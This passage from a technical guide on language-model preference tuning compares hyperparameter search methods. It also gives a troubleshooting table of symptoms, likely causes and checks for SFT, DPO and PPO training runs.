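More sophisticated search methods seem unlikely to help at this scale. Mahadik and colleagues simulated five methods on surfaces fitted to their results. Random search ignores earlier outcomes, TPE and CQR use finished runs to propose new settings, ASHA stops weak runs early, and BOHB combines proposals with early stopping. With a budget of about 16 full runs, only CQR clearly beat random search on all four kinds of surface. The team reports each model size separately for one kind, and there no method beat random search by more than 0.02 standard deviations at 1.7 billion parameters. With a budget of about two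 full runs, the methods were indistinguishable.

### Symptoms, causes and checks

If no setting in the search works well, the training code may be the cause. Huang and colleagues warn against using the same token to end an answer and to pad short answers to a common length. If the two share a token, the program ignores it during SFT, and the model never learns to stop. They also turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, because it changes the token probabilities that PPO compares.

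The table leaves out a fall in the chosen answer's probability because that alone is not a reliable sign of damage. Huang and colleagues also saw this fall in their DPO runs.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss improves but chat scores don't | The gap between the given answers is widening without improving what the model writes | Score several checkpoints against the SFT model |
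| All settings score about the same | Learning rates too low, or answers too similar for the judge | Measure KL divergence from the SFT model, then try a rate ten times higher |
| The trained model is worse than the SFT model | Learning rate too high, or settings copied from another size or dataset | Score an early checkpoint, then repeat at half the rate |
| Two judges rank the settings differently | Small quality differences, or a bias towards length or position | Swap the answer order and have people compare a sample |
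| Win rate and answer length rise together | Longer chosen answers in the data, or a judge that favours length | Compare win rates at matched lengths |
| Chat scores rise but maths scores fall | Too much drift, or a change in answer format | Rescore the maths answers with a lenient rule |
| Answers run on to the length limit | The end token also serves as padding | Confirm that the SFT loss includes the end token |
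| Different seeds give identical results | The seed doesn't reach the component that orders the data | Compare the first batch of each run |
| One seed fails and the others don't | An unstable setting close to overoptimisation | Compare KL divergence across seeds, then lower the rate or stop earlier |
| PPO's probability ratios differ from 1 before the first update | Dropout is on, or the two probability calculations differ | Turn dropout off and recompute the ratios |
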